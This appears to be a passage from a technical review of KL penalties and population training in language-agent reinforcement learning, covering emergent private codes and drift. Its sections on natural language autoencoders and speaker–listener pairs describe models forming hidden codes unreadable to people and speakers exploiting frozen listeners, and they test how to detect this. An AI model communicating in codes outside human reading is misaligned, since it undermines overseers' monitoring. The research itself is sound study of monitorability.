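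The logarithm also splits into two terms. The first, $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, favours messages that are likely under the reference, and the second, $-\log\pi$, favours variety. Jaques and colleagues compared the full penalty with a simpler version that used only the first term, and noted that the simpler objective has a deterministic optimum. In the three-message example at $\beta=0.1$, the simpler version would lead the agent to use clear English every time, while under the full penalty it would still use vague English 8% of the time. Lee and colleagues' language-model reward in the translation game had this simpler form.

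### Which kinds of drift does it discourage?

How a KL penalty holds a model near its reference depends on what information the reference receives. Havrylov and Titov used a language model trained on image captions as the reference, but did not give it the picture from the current round. They called this a "weak form of grounding" because their agents could use ordinary words with new meanings, such as "red" for blue things.

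The game with a cup and a key shows why. Suppose a language model without access to the object gives the words "cup" and "key" a probability of one half each. A second reference does see the object and names it correctly 90% of the time. The penalties, in nats per round, are:

| Speaker | Reference without the object | Reference with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the English word | 0.69 | 0.11 |
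| Always uses the other word | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Picks a word at random | 0 | 0.51 |

Against the first reference, swapping the two words costs nothing extra. Worse, the only speaker that escapes the penalty is the one whose words have no connection with the object. This follows from a general identity. If $p$ is a language model that does not see the input, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p\big)\Big]=I(x;m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi\,\big\|\,p\big)$$

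where $\bar\pi$ is the speaker's overall distribution of messages and $I(x;m)$ is the information that a message carries about the input. Such a penalty is a tax on informative messages, whether or not they use words in their usual senses. It may partly explain why success in Havrylov and Titov's game, with 128 pictures to choose from, was 95.65% without the penalty and 52.51% with it.

A reference that receives the same input as the speaker can also limit semantic drift. With such a reference, the penalty in the table is 2.2 nats higher for the swapped code than for English. Ziegler and colleagues used this property when they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

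But the protection is limited by what the reference model knows, because the penalty preserves that model's errors along with its fluency. Ziegler and colleagues found that only 6 of 30 summaries by the original GPT-2 were accurate on each of two datasets. Their trained models produced 26 and 29 accurate summaries out of 30, mainly because training on human judgements had led them to copy whole sentences from the source.

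With either kind of reference, the penalty does not account for changes in the listener, because it compares only two distributions over the speaker's messages. Suppose that a picture allows two true captions, "Mike has a hat" and "Jenny is smiling", and that the reference uses each half the time. The speaker could use the first whenever the hat is yellow and the second whenever it is not, and the trained listener could learn the convention. The penalty would be 0.69 nats per message, or 0.07 points at $\beta=0.1$. For the one-in-a-million code, used every time, it would be 13.8 nats, or 1.38 points. The penalty is therefore small for a private convention built from ordinary, true sentences, and it is zero if only the listener's interpretation shifts. A separate penalty on the listener's choices could address that case, but it would need a reference listener that interprets messages as people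 do.

### The two directions

The usual penalty averages over the agent's messages, while the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference's. Most papers on language models call the first "reverse" and the second "forward", though Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for the second. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the usual direction makes the agent concentrate on messages that are likely under the reference, while the opposite one makes it keep some probability on everything the reference produces.

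Tang and Munos give the optimum for the opposite direction:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{opp}}(m)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)}{\lambda-r(m)}$$

The number $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-message example at $\beta=0.1$, this formula gives clear English 20%, vague English 8% and the private code 72%, whereas the usual penalty kept the code at 0.003%. The opposite penalty penalizes the agent only for making the reference's messages rarer. Cutting English from nearly 100% to 28% adds a penalty of 1.3 nats, or 0.13 points, which is much less than the reward gained from the code. The code's own rarity has almost no effect, so a code with a probability of one in a billion would also get 72%.

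In return, the opposite direction keeps English from disappearing. At $\beta=0.02$, vague English keeps a share of 1.6%, while the usual penalty nearly eliminates it. Sullivan and Koller also define language drift in this direction, so it would heavily penalise the speaker that describes every picture as "a man is standing outside". The usual penalty on that speaker would be small wherever the caption was plausible.

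The usual direction of the KL penalty is therefore much stronger than the opposite one at keeping out private codes. Experiments that compare the two generally measure something else. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), which trained a small model on mathematics, found that the usual direction gave better accuracy, and suggested that the opposite one kept the model's outputs more varied than the task required. It did not test whether the reasoning stayed readable.

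### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible message, so training programs estimate it from the messages that the agent happens to send. Three estimators are common. With $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)/\pi(m)$, they are:

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

Suppose an agent sends message A 50% of the time and message B 50%, while the reference sends A 25% of the time and B 75%. The agent's true KL divergence from the reference is 0.144 nats.

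| Message sent | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

The first estimator is right on average but noisy, and can be negative for a single message. The second is slightly wrong on average, though its error is small when the two models are close. The third is right on average, is never negative, and usually varies less, which made it popular.

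A program can use the estimate in two places. One option is to subtract it from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did:

$$R(x,m)=r(x,m)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m\mid x)}$$

The learning rule then treats $R$ as an ordinary score. The other method adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, made this method common.

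Tang and Munos showed that the second method usually computes the wrong gradient. The agent's parameters affect the average in two ways, by changing the value of the estimate for a given message and by changing how often the agent sends that message:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k\big]+\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(m)\big]$$

Differentiating the estimate produces only the first part of the gradient, and subtracting the estimate from the reward produces only the second. Whether the missing part matters depends on the estimator, and even an accurate estimate of the penalty can give the wrong gradient. For $k_1$ the first part averages exactly zero, so $k_1$ is correct in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. Using $k_3$ in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with the two distributions swapped. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct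 gradient, even though $k_2$ is a slightly inaccurate estimate.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of these combinations on two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The third column below shows the average push against message A in the two-message example, measured on its log-odds.

| Estimator | Place | Push against A (correct value 0.275) | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
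|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | 0.275 | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | 0.250 | Stable |

The algebra may explain the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward. The push equals the correct gradient minus the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. Near the reference, these two gradients almost cancel, and further away their difference can have the wrong sign. For example, if the agent sent A 5% of the time and the reference sent it 25% of the time, the penalty would make A even rarer.

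Of the two stable combinations, $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. At $\beta=0.05$, one model scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. The other model's gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues recommend the correct gradient as the default.

With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty corrects a drifted word only indirectly. The update for each sampled token is proportional to $\rho$, which is 0.0002 for "punk" in the earlier example, so sampling "punk" causes almost no correction. The correction comes when the speaker samples words that the reference prefers, and those samples become rarer as drift proceeds. By contrast, $k_1$ in the reward penalizes "punk" by 8.5 nats each time it is sampled.

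This matters more when the model is far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They suggest that the model stayed so close to its reference that both directions of the KL divergence had nearly the same value. They also trained the small model to match a 70-billion-parameter model that was initially far from it. There, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but $k_3$ in the loss barely did. They expected that the difference might also appear in long reinforcement learning runs, but did not test this.

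Many programs also make the error of adding up a separate loss for each token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster when they included that effect. Shah and colleagues point out that in large training runs, the model that generated the text is often several updates older than the model that learns from it. None of their four combinations is exact in that setting, although $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss still stabilised training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes two replacement estimators intended to give correct gradients with less noise.

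### Choosing beta

A suitable value of beta depends on the scale of the reward, because beta converts nats into the reward's units. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving beta. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, then used a fixed beta of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor human ratings at betas of 0 and 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which used a reward for correct mathematics, reports that a beta of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy.

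A fixed beta does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust beta after each update:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_t-D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

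Here $D_t$ is the current divergence, and "clip" limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is twice the target, beta rises by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates. If the divergence is well below the target, beta falls by 2% per update. The controller therefore also loosens the penalty when the model has moved less than the chosen distance, until it has moved that far. This makes runs easier to compare, but it is an odd choice for someone who wants as little drift as possible.

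Controllers can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes runs in which reward began to fall midway because the model had already moved so far from its reference that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also responds to accumulated error and to the rate of change, with a target divergence of 0.10 to 0.20 nats per token.

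Controlling the divergence exactly does not determine what kind of change the model makes. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats for cheerful story continuations of 24 tokens. In the three-message example, the best agent allowed 10 nats of divergence would use the private code about three quarters of the time. A model could also diverge by 10 nats by choosing slightly more cheerful words throughout, which any reader would understand.

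The reference matters as much as the coefficient $\beta$. Some methods periodically replace the reference with the latest trained model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds of training give the same result as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Five rounds at the apparently safe value of 0.1 would therefore give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.02$, with the private code in 84% of messages.

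## Did the KL penalty keep agents understandable to people in language games?

A KL penalty can keep a speaker's sentences close to ordinary English, but people may still not understand what the speaker means. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by giving human listeners messages from speakers trained with and without the penalty. People understood the speaker trained with the penalty somewhat better, though not as well as they had understood the same speaker before it was trained on reward.

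### The cartoon game

The pictures of Mike and Jenny came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of about 10,000 cartoon images with around six human captions each. Each round used two images, so guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers made an easy set of image pairs and a difficult set, in which the two images were more alike.

The speaker was first trained on human captions to describe images. An image network turned the target image into a list of numbers, and an LSTM (a small recurrent network, common before today's language models) turned the numbers into a caption, one word at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned the speaker with REINFORCE, using a reward of 1 if the listener chose the right image and −1 if it chose the wrong one. In the main experiments, the listener learned at the same time by comparing its choice with the correct answer after each round.

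The fine-tuned speaker never saw the distractor, because the pretrained captioner took only one image. It could learn from the reward which details are useful in general, but it could not choose details to suit a particular pair. Human captions give a rough idea of how well such a speaker could do. People given a random human caption of the target chose correctly 81% of the time on the difficult pairs. When a human speaker who could see both images picked the caption, listeners chose correctly 97% of the time, though this was measured over only 50 rounds.

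### With and without the penalty

These are the results on the difficult pairs, with 400 human judgements per speaker:

| Speaker | Success with trained partner | Success with people | Log-likelihood of messages | Word overlap with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, never fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | 0.70 |

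Without the penalty, fine-tuning raised success with the trained partner by 5 points and lowered success with people by 16. The penalty brought the log-likelihood, a measure of fluency, nearly back to the captioner's level, but it recovered only 7 of the 16 points lost with people.

The penalised speaker also lost some fluency. The score of −442 comes from the speaker that kept repeating "camping", so a better score is weak evidence of fluency. A typical message from the penalised speaker was roughly 20 times less probable than one from the captioner, and it shared fewer three-word sequences with the human captions (0.22 against 0.30). For one camping scene, the penalised speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but uses the wrong preposition.

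The size of the penalty may explain why such errors survived. Lazaridou and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1. A caption that succeeds 77% of the time receives an average reward of 0.54, while a message that always succeeds receives 1. At that coefficient, the difference of 0.46 offsets the penalty for 4.6 nats of divergence. If the penalty applied to whole messages in the usual direction, the optimal speaker would use the more successful message more often even if the captioner assigned it a probability up to about 100 times lower. Such a penalty would allow odd English, but not a code that the captioner would almost never produce.

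The penalty's 7-point benefit is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 9-point loss relative to the captioner is nearly three times its standard error, but annotators in a different session received the captioner's messages, so some of that loss could reflect a difference between the two groups of annotators.

The frozen listener that the researchers used as a quick substitute for people was misleading here. It succeeded 77% of the time with the penalised speaker and 73% with the captioner, but people did better with the captioner.

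### Training on captions and reward together

A researcher can keep training the speaker on human captions while it learns the game, instead of penalising distance from a reference model. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this multi-task method with two weights on the caption training. At a weight of 0.1, the speaker succeeded 94% of the time with its partner and 71% with people. At a weight of 1, the figures were 90% and 69%. The heavier weight made the messages much more fluent, raising their log-likelihood from −18.08 to −10.68, but people understood them no better.

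The multi-task speakers therefore did about as well with people as the speaker trained with the KL penalty, but the gap between their success with their partner and with people was about twice as large. One possible reason is that training on human captions works like a KL penalty in the opposite direction, which does little to keep out private codes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the multi-task speakers, though, because they learned the game far better. The penalised speaker had gained only 2 points with its partner, so it had developed little private convention.

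Mixing the two kinds of training can help people under other conditions. In *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), people matched captions to the right image more easily as the weight on the game's reward increased. The reward came from a retrieval model that already worked on human captions, rather than from a listener adapting to the speaker.

### Choosing among a frozen captioner's sentences

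The speaker that people understood best did not change its captioner at all. The captioner proposed 20 sentences about the target, and a separate component, called a reranker, learned from the reward which one to send. In the most successful version, the "noisy channel" speaker, the probability of choosing a candidate $s$ was

$$\pi(s)\;\propto\;p(\text{target}\mid s,\ \text{both images})\;\times\;p(s\mid\text{target})$$

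The first factor is the speaker's estimate of the chance that a listener who hears $s$ will pick the target. The second is the captioner's probability for $s$. Reward training changed only the first factor. This speaker succeeded 83% of the time with its partner and 86% with people, and it was the only speaker using machine-written captions that did significantly better with people than the original captioner.

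Freezing the captioner is a harder constraint than a penalty because no reward can overcome it. The reranker can send a message only if the message appears among the 20 samples. If the captioner produces $m$ with probability $p(m)$ in each sample, then

$$\pi(m)\le 20\,p(m),\qquad \log\frac{\pi(m)}{p(m)}\le\ln 20\approx 3.0$$

A code that the captioner produces once in a million samples could therefore make up at most one message in 50,000. A KL penalty sets no such limit. Freezing also prevents the reward from damaging the captioner's grammar, because training on the reward never changes the captioner's parameters.

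But a speaker that only reranks samples cannot learn to write better sentences. If the captioner mentions the distinguishing detail in 5% of its samples, at least one of 20 candidates will contain it 64% of the time. That figure falls to 18% if the detail appears in 1% of samples, and to 2% if it appears in 0.1%. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the method to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, because many of its samples would not fit the situation. The quality of the candidates mattered even in their own game. Another reranker, which learned a direct score for each sentence, reached 81% with people when it chose among the captioner's sentences and 93% when it chose among human ones.

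Freezing doesn't guarantee that words keep their meanings either. The second reranker, the speaker that sent "the tent is in the tree", succeeded 92% of the time with its partner when it chose among machine-written candidates, 11 percentage points more than with people.

The rerankers also saw both images, an advantage unrelated to freezing. The noisy channel speaker achieved 86%, compared with 81% for random human captions, so some of its success must come from choosing captions to suit the distractor. The experiment therefore does not show how a speaker with a KL penalty would have compared if it had also seen both images.

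### A pact in true English

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether agents could develop a private convention even when every possible message was fluent and true. They replaced the captioner's samples with captions that people had written for the target. They also varied how much of the two agents the game could change, by training or freezing the networks that process the images.

| What the speaker and listener could change | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
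|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption, with both image networks frozen | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Also the speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Also the listener's image network | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more parts adapted, the partners understood each other better, but people understood the speaker less well. The researchers compare this to the "conceptual pacts" that pairs of people form in conversation when they settle on a way to refer to something.

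The message "Mike has a hat", sent when Mike wore a hat in both images, illustrates how a pact could develop. If the listener happens to pick the darker image slightly more often after this message, the speaker gets more reward by sending it when the target is the darker image and a different caption when it is not. The listener sees the right answer after each round, so it learns that the message usually goes with the darker image and relies on brightness even more. Each step increases the reward, although every caption remains true. The speaker has several captions to choose from and needs to indicate only one of two images, so its choice of caption can easily carry such a signal. Training the image networks may make this easier, because the agents can learn to detect whatever visual feature their convention uses.

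The rise in partner success is well beyond sampling error. The 4-point fall in success with people is less certain, at about twice its standard error if each figure again comes from 400 judgements. Even after the fall, people's 88% success rate was higher than with any of the speakers that used machine-written captions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a pact can form in good English than that such pacts do much harm. A KL penalty would have done little to prevent this pact, since a good reference model would assign high probability to all the captions.

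### A listener that does not learn

Two agents can form a pact only if they adapt to each other, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with the frozen listener. That listener had learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the target from the distractor.

| Speaker | People, after training with a learning partner | Frozen listener, after training with it | People, after training with the frozen listener |
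|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reranker with a direct score | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Noisy channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The penalised speaker gained 6 points with people, which suggests that co-adaptation had caused much of its earlier loss. But it still did slightly worse than the captioner that was never fine-tuned. All four speakers also did better with the frozen listener than with people. A frozen listener cannot adapt to a new convention, but a speaker can learn to exploit its fixed mistakes and preferences.

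The study is a limited test of the KL penalty. It used one collection of cartoons, small networks with a vocabulary of 2,685 words, and a single penalty coefficient, and it doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs. A heavier penalty could presumably have brought human success back to 78% by preventing the speaker from changing. It would be more useful to make a fine-tuned speaker easier to understand than its reference, and later work with larger models has found that some combination of penalty, reward and listener can do this.

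### Better listeners and larger speakers

*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a speaker whose captions became easier for people to understand after fine-tuning without a KL penalty. The speaker wrote captions with GPT-2, and its reward came from a frozen copy of CLIP, a model trained to match images and text on 400 million pairs. The researchers used a very small learning rate, which may have limited drift. People then used the captions to pick the target from ten similar web images. Their accuracy was 36.2% with the original speaker's captions, 47.6% with the fine-tuned speaker's, and 42.8% with the human captions from the web.

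The fine-tuned captions were also less like the human ones, with BLEU falling from 7.32 to 3.92. This helped because many of the human captions were vague or made sense only on the original web page. For one picture, the original speaker copied the human caption exactly, "digital art selected for the #", while the fine-tuned one wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Moving away from the reference is harmful only to the extent that the reference already communicates well, and here a strong KL penalty would have kept the speaker closer to captions like the first.

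The closest modern counterpart to the cartoon experiment is in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026). The speaker was Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that had to describe one object in a photograph so that a listener could point to it. Wright and Suhr trained speakers with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and frozen machine listeners, then tested them with people. A trial counted as a success if at least two of three people clicked on the right object.

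| Speaker | Success with people | Words per message |
|---|---|---|
| Original Molmo | 75.2% | 15.4 |
| Rewarded when the listener found the object | 86.0% | 18.1 |
| Rewarded only for words up to the moment the listener first found it | 66.8% | 2.0 |
| Human speakers | 92.5% | 3.4 |

The first kind of training raised human success by almost 11 points, while the penalised speaker in the cartoon game never achieved such a gain. The improvement could come from the more capable models, the frozen listener or both. But the second kind of training, which used the same penalty with a different reward, lowered human success by more than 8 points. Its reward encouraged the speaker to stop as soon as the machine listener had found the object, and the speaker described a man in a pink shirt simply as "Man".

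Wright and Suhr also removed the penalty from a speaker that learned from a different listener, which predicts where people look as they hear each word. Without the penalty, the speaker earned a higher reward late in training, but its messages shrank to one or two tokens and it did worse with a separate machine listener. Wright and Suhr did not test that speaker with people, so the comparison shows only that the penalty prevented a collapse in the form of the messages, much as it had in 2020.

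Some stranger habits persisted despite the KL penalty. One speaker put double spaces in 53% of its messages and sometimes split words apart, which disrupted the computer voice that read the messages to people. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the machine listener more chances to find the object. Another speaker occasionally sent only coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people cannot. When the researchers applied the same settings to two other vision-language models, the gains did not carry over consistently. Several versions of one model ended up sending messages of about one word, and the researchers attribute this partly to not having tuned the KL coefficient for that model.

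Supervised training on only about 88 human-written descriptions worked nearly as well as the best of this training. It raised Molmo's success with a machine listener from 46% to 60%, and the resulting speaker used 3.3 words per message. The best speaker in the table above reached 62% with the same listener but used 19.7 words. Further training on two of the gaze-based rewards made the supervised speaker worse.

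A private convention can even be useful when the person helps to make it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used simulated games to train Gemma-3-12B, a vision-language model, to describe the same few images repeatedly, preferring the shortest description that a machine listener understood. The trained speaker then played with people, who saw the right answer after each guess. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success increased by about 15%. By the end, a phrase could mean more to the pair than to an outsider, as with "Mike has a hat", but this time the human listener knew from the earlier rounds what the phrase referred to.

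### When two large models learn together

Joint training of a speaker and a listener has returned in interpretability research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the target is an activation, a long list of numbers from inside a language model. The speaker describes the activation in English, and the listener tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the description is accurate, a person can read it to learn what the model was representing.

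The reward measures only reconstruction accuracy, so the researchers used two safeguards to keep the descriptions readable. They first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then added a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty penalizes the speaker for diverging from the version of itself that had just been trained on the summaries. In early experiments without those summaries, the text in some runs became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

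With both safeguards, the text stayed readable, although the writing steadily got worse. To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the listener was not relying much on exact wording or order. But these tests could miss a code in which one thing consistently stands for another. If the speaker wrote "mirror" whenever the activation represented a lamp, a French translation would still mention a mirror, and the listener could decode it as a lamp.

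Replacing the listener is a better test for that kind of code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small speaker–listener pairs on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the pairs came to use false statements that the listener relied on. When an independently trained listener replaced the original, the share of false statements that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True statements kept their effect, so the false ones had been part of a code private to the original pair.

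Denamganaï (2026) proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a reconstruction score cannot establish whether outsiders will correctly read the descriptions a pair of models uses, because the score stays the same if both models switch to a different code. Tests of large, publicly available pairs with replacement listeners then found signs of a private convention in the pair for Gemma-3-12B but not in the pair for Qwen2.5-7B.

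Yet the descriptions from both pairs were unreliable on details. An AI judge that read them could usually tell which conversation an activation came from, but had trouble separating a true account of that conversation from a similar false one. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. Qwen's descriptions did not contain enough accurate detail to rule out the false account. A private code does not explain this failure, because the descriptions were in readable English that an unfamiliar listener could use as well as the original one.

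## Why should talking to many partners preserve a common language?

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) note that twins often develop a private language, but that most people keep to a common one, even if it is somewhat less efficient, because they talk to many others every day. Their paper, *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, uses this observation as the basis for community regularisation, which trains an agent with several partners.

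### When a private code stops paying

Suppose a speaker that uses English could switch to a private code. The switch would raise its success rate by 0.10 with one partner, who knows the code, and lower it by 0.06 with each of the others. If the speaker has $k$ partners and meets them equally often, its average reward changes by

$$\Delta_k=\frac{0.10-0.06\,(k-1)}{k}$$

| Partners | Average change in reward |
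|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.02 |
| 3 | −0.007 |
| 10 | −0.044 |

The code still gives a net benefit with two partners, but not with three. In general, it gives one as long as $k$ is below a threshold of one plus the ratio of gain to loss, about 2.7 here. Deterring a more useful code takes more partners. One that gained 0.30 with its single partner would still give a net benefit with five. The deterrent is also weak near the threshold. A change of 0.007 is about as large as the sampling error in a success rate over 5,000 rounds, so an agent would learn from it slowly.

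The argument depends on how often the speaker meets a partner that has learned the code. If this happens in a fraction $w$ of rounds, the average change is $0.10w-0.06(1-w)$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds 0.375. If one of three partners has learned the code and partners are drawn at random, $w$ is one third, just below the threshold. If the speaker met that partner in half of its rounds, it would gain 0.02 on average. Long blocks of training with one partner cause the same problem, because the speaker effectively has only one partner within each block.

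The speaker must also be unable to tell its partners apart. Otherwise it can use the code with the partner that can decode it and English with the rest, which gains 0.03 on average with three partners and loses nothing.

Finally, the other partners must not learn the code. If a second partner out of three learns it, the average change becomes +0.047. This is hard to prevent because the partners are learning too, and a listener earns more reward by adapting to whatever the speaker does. The loss of 0.06 may therefore be temporary. The argument explains why a lone agent would not start using a code, but not why a group would abandon one that has already spread.

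### Any shared language will do

Once every partner knows the code, using it loses no reward with anyone, and a speaker that went back to English would be misunderstood. In the game with a cup and a key, a population in which everyone says "key" for the cup earns full reward. Training with many partners would discourage that population from changing its swapped words as strongly as it would discourage an English-speaking population from changing its English. Agents keep using English only because they start from it, or because something else ties them to it, such as a KL penalty or continued training on human text.

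Training with several partners can lead agents that start without any language to agree on an arbitrary code. In *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents had to collect the more valuable of two items on a grid. Each agent saw the value of only one item and could send one of four symbols at every step. Agents trained as a pair succeeded in 98.7% of games together, but an agent playing with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5%, so it could not understand the language it produced. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded with copies of themselves in 94.4% of games.

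A third agent pushes the other two toward a common language because it has to understand both. Suppose A and B speak different codes, in which the same word means "cup" for A and "key" for B. C cannot interpret that word correctly for both, so A and B must come to speak alike. Two agents alone don't have this conflict, because A can speak one code and understand the other. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues prove a version of this result for any three agents that all succeed with one another. Their proof assumes that an agent does worse as its partner's language moves away from the one it knows.

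The third agent helps only if all three agents meet. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game with two states and two actions, repeating each arrangement 1,000 times. The agents took turns as sender and receiver, and the sender never saw which action the receiver chose. All groups learned to earn nearly the maximum reward, but they differed in how often the receiver took the action the sender would have taken on hearing the same signal. This happened in 49% of rounds for pairs, 98% for three agents that all met, and 50% when two of the three never met each other. The researchers then let those two meet, but after 10,000 more rounds the group's average reward had settled at only 0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1.

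Agarwal and colleagues used an arrangement of this last kind, in which one hub agent had three partners that talked only to it. The incentive argument applies to the hub but not to its partners, because they have no one else to confuse.

### Listeners can learn several codes

Many experiments also give each agent a fixed role, either speaker or listener. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, point out that this removes the pressure to agree on a common language. A listener can learn every speaker's code, as long as no message means different things from different speakers. It does not need to be told who is speaking, because it can tell from the words.

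Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. They trained populations of ten agents, which began without a language, to pick out one of two objects in an image using a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. When five agents always spoke and five always listened, they succeeded 97.9% of the time, but two speakers describing the same scene chose the same symbol only 1.6% of the time. The population used about 20 symbols for 95% of its messages, enough for each speaker to have four of its own. Agreement rose to 53.8% when all agents took both roles, and to 94.1% when listeners also learned to imitate the symbols they heard. With imitation, the population needed only about four symbols.

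Agents that start with English could do the same with spare words. If one speaker drifts from "cup" to "flute" and another to "trumpet", a listener can learn both words, and neither speaker loses reward.

Michel and colleagues propose a way to stop listeners from adapting to every speaker. They attach each listener to one speaker and train it only on that speaker's messages, while the speaker still earns rewards when other listeners understand it. A speaker with an unusual code therefore keeps losing reward with those listeners. The researchers arranged 20 speaker–listener pairs in a ring, where each pair communicated only with its neighbours, and then tested agents that had never communicated with each other. The new training raised their success from 5.4% to 96.2% on photographs, but only from 7.8% to 40.4% on abstract objects.

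### One questioner, three answerers

Agarwal and colleagues tested community regularisation on agents that had first learned English. They used the visual dialogue game of Das and colleagues, in which the answerer can see a photograph and the questioner has only its caption. After each exchange $t$, the questioner predicts $y_t$, a list of 4,096 numbers that an image network would produce for the photograph. Both agents receive the reward

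$$r_t=d(y_{t-1},y^*)-d(y_t,y^*)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct list and $d$ is the distance between two lists. The reward is positive when the exchange brings the prediction closer to the photograph, whether or not a person could follow it.

The agents first made 15 passes through a collection of human dialogues, learning separately to ask and to answer as people do. The researchers then copied the trained parameters to make either one questioner and three answerers, or three questioners and one answerer. Reinforcement learning repeated the following steps:

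1. For each batch of images, draw one questioner and one answerer at random.
2. Let these two hold a dialogue of ten exchanges about each image.
3. Update both of them with REINFORCE, and leave the other agents unchanged.

When a single pair was trained in the same way for comparison, its language deteriorated badly. In one exchange the questioner asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replied "you couldn't be late teens, his".

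To measure the answerer's language, they had the answerer rank 100 candidate answers to each question, one of which came from the human dialogue. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the human answer's position, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first.

| Training | MRR | Mean position of human answer | Human answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only | 0.610 | 5.32 | 72.7% |
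| One questioner, one answerer | 0.459 | 7.10 | 72.3% |
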